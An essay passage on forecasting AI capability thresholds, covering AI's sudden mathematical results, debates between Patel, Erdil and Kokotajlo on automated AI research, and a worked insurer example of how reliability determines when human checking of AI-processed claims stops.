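Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, noted on 13 September that AI systems had gone in three years from failing to add two numbers to resolving major open questions, and expected the trend to continue for another year. His forecast has held so far in the months since. But he made it after the first major results, and the trend he relied on was a list of impressive achievements with no scale for measuring the distance between them.

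Extrapolating time horizons would have given a badly wrong date for when AI would solve famous mathematical problems. The Olympiad allows about an hour and a half per problem. If mathematicians had spent a total of 100 working years, or 200,000 hours, on a typical famous problem, AI's time horizon would have had to double 17 times to reach it. At one doubling every 131 days from the gold-medal scores in July 2025, that would have happened in 2031, but AI solved the Riemann hypothesis 16 months after those scores.

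Pretraining loss may have given an earlier signal, since OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. But OpenAI published its loss record only after most of those results, and even its own researchers could not have identified 0.76 as a threshold until they saw what a model at that level could do.

Part of the suddenness also reflects when companies chose to try their models on these problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results on one day in October. About 63% of these fully solve the problem, and another 27% solve special cases. The same progress would have looked more gradual if OpenAI had released each result as the model found it, or had tried the problems with earlier models. Still, progress was clearly very fast compared with the previous record.

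The results are much weaker evidence about economic value. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each one took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result, far less than a mathematician's salary for the time such a problem would take. But this comparison doesn't show what anyone would pay for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he is sure that some of their ideas would eventually have practical value.

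Even people who do mathematics gain less from AI than its ability to prove theorems would suggest. Dynomight estimates that they are about 50% more productive with AI, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Finding theorems worth proving, writing them up and understanding the results still take time. If AI had eliminated some parts of the work and left the rest unchanged, a 50% gain would mean that those parts had taken up only a third of the working day.

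Mathematics therefore shows that AI can cross a capability threshold suddenly and with little warning. It doesn't show a jump in economic value, and a forecaster who predicted the proofs exactly would still have known little about revenue.

### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about the future of AI largely because of these results. In a 2025 interview with the Limitless Podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will then match the best experts in every field by 2030.

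Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is good at. Ord has pointed out that current systems can prove theorems but show little sign of asking powerful new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies have little interest in theory for its own sake and want methods that measurably improve their models. A system that tries thousands of ideas and keeps those that reduce the loss would be valuable even if it never proposed a new theory.

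He also cites signs that this has begun. By August 2026, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. After three months inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, separates this forecast from claims about ordinary jobs. He says that a model that can solve Millennium problems still can't be his video editor, and that AI remains worse than people at almost everything. In his view, AI would become valuable across the economy only after AI research had produced much more general systems. That would make automated AI research the threshold that matters. The economic effects of crossing it depend on a feedback loop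 that nobody has observed running for long.

Ege Erdil, who co-authored the 2023 argument for explosive growth and now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that loop. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts the same chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

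Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how much AI could improve with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects software improvements to keep leading to further improvements for a long time, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely. The mathematical results show that AI can find solutions quickly when a computer can check them, but they don't settle the disagreement because they don't show how many large improvements in AI training remain to be found or how much computing power it takes to test each one.

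Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easier to check than most forecasts about AGI because they specify a task and a date. But a robot that folds laundry at human speed might not save any labour if it drops one shirt in ten and someone has to stand beside it.

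### What a usable advance test would need

The policy researcher Helen Toner recommends that anyone who expects AI to cause a sudden change should name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. For an economic threshold, the explanation has to connect a measure of capability to a decision customers will make differently. It has to state the task, the level of reliability, the cost of checking the work and a date.

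Suppose an insurer handles thousands of simple claims a month. An employee takes 30 minutes to process a claim by hand, or five minutes to check one prepared by AI. A wrong decision creates an average of 500 minutes of work for the insurer, including rare but time-consuming disputes. Under the rule for dropping the last check, the insurer should stop checking once the AI gets about 99% of claims right. A forecaster could then predict that AI will reach 99% on this insurer's claims by a certain month, and that the insurer will stop checking them soon afterwards.

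The insurer's profits would not jump at that point. At 99%, it stops spending five minutes checking each claim but loses an expected five minutes per claim to errors, so it still saves about 25 minutes per claim. The saving then rises gradually to 29.5 minutes as the success rate reaches 99.9%. Checking time, however, falls from five minutes to zero as soon as the success rate reaches 99%. A test of whether AI has crossed the threshold should therefore measure the hours people spend checking as well as profit.

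Reliability is quicker to test when the task is short. If the AI handles 300 new claims without a mistake, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the AI's true success rate is at least 99%. Checking each claim for five minutes would take 25 hours, although finding mistakes that a quick check would miss takes longer. The same test at METR's one-month marker would need 300 month-long projects, and people would need 25 person-years to complete each project once for comparison.

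A forecast needs a date because without one it can never be proved wrong. It also needs a measure that people can track before then, such as the AI's success rate on each quarter's claims. If the success rate is still 97% on the forecast date, the forecaster was wrong about capability. If it has reached 99% but the insurer still checks every claim, either the forecaster underestimated the cost of mistakes or adoption was slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe.
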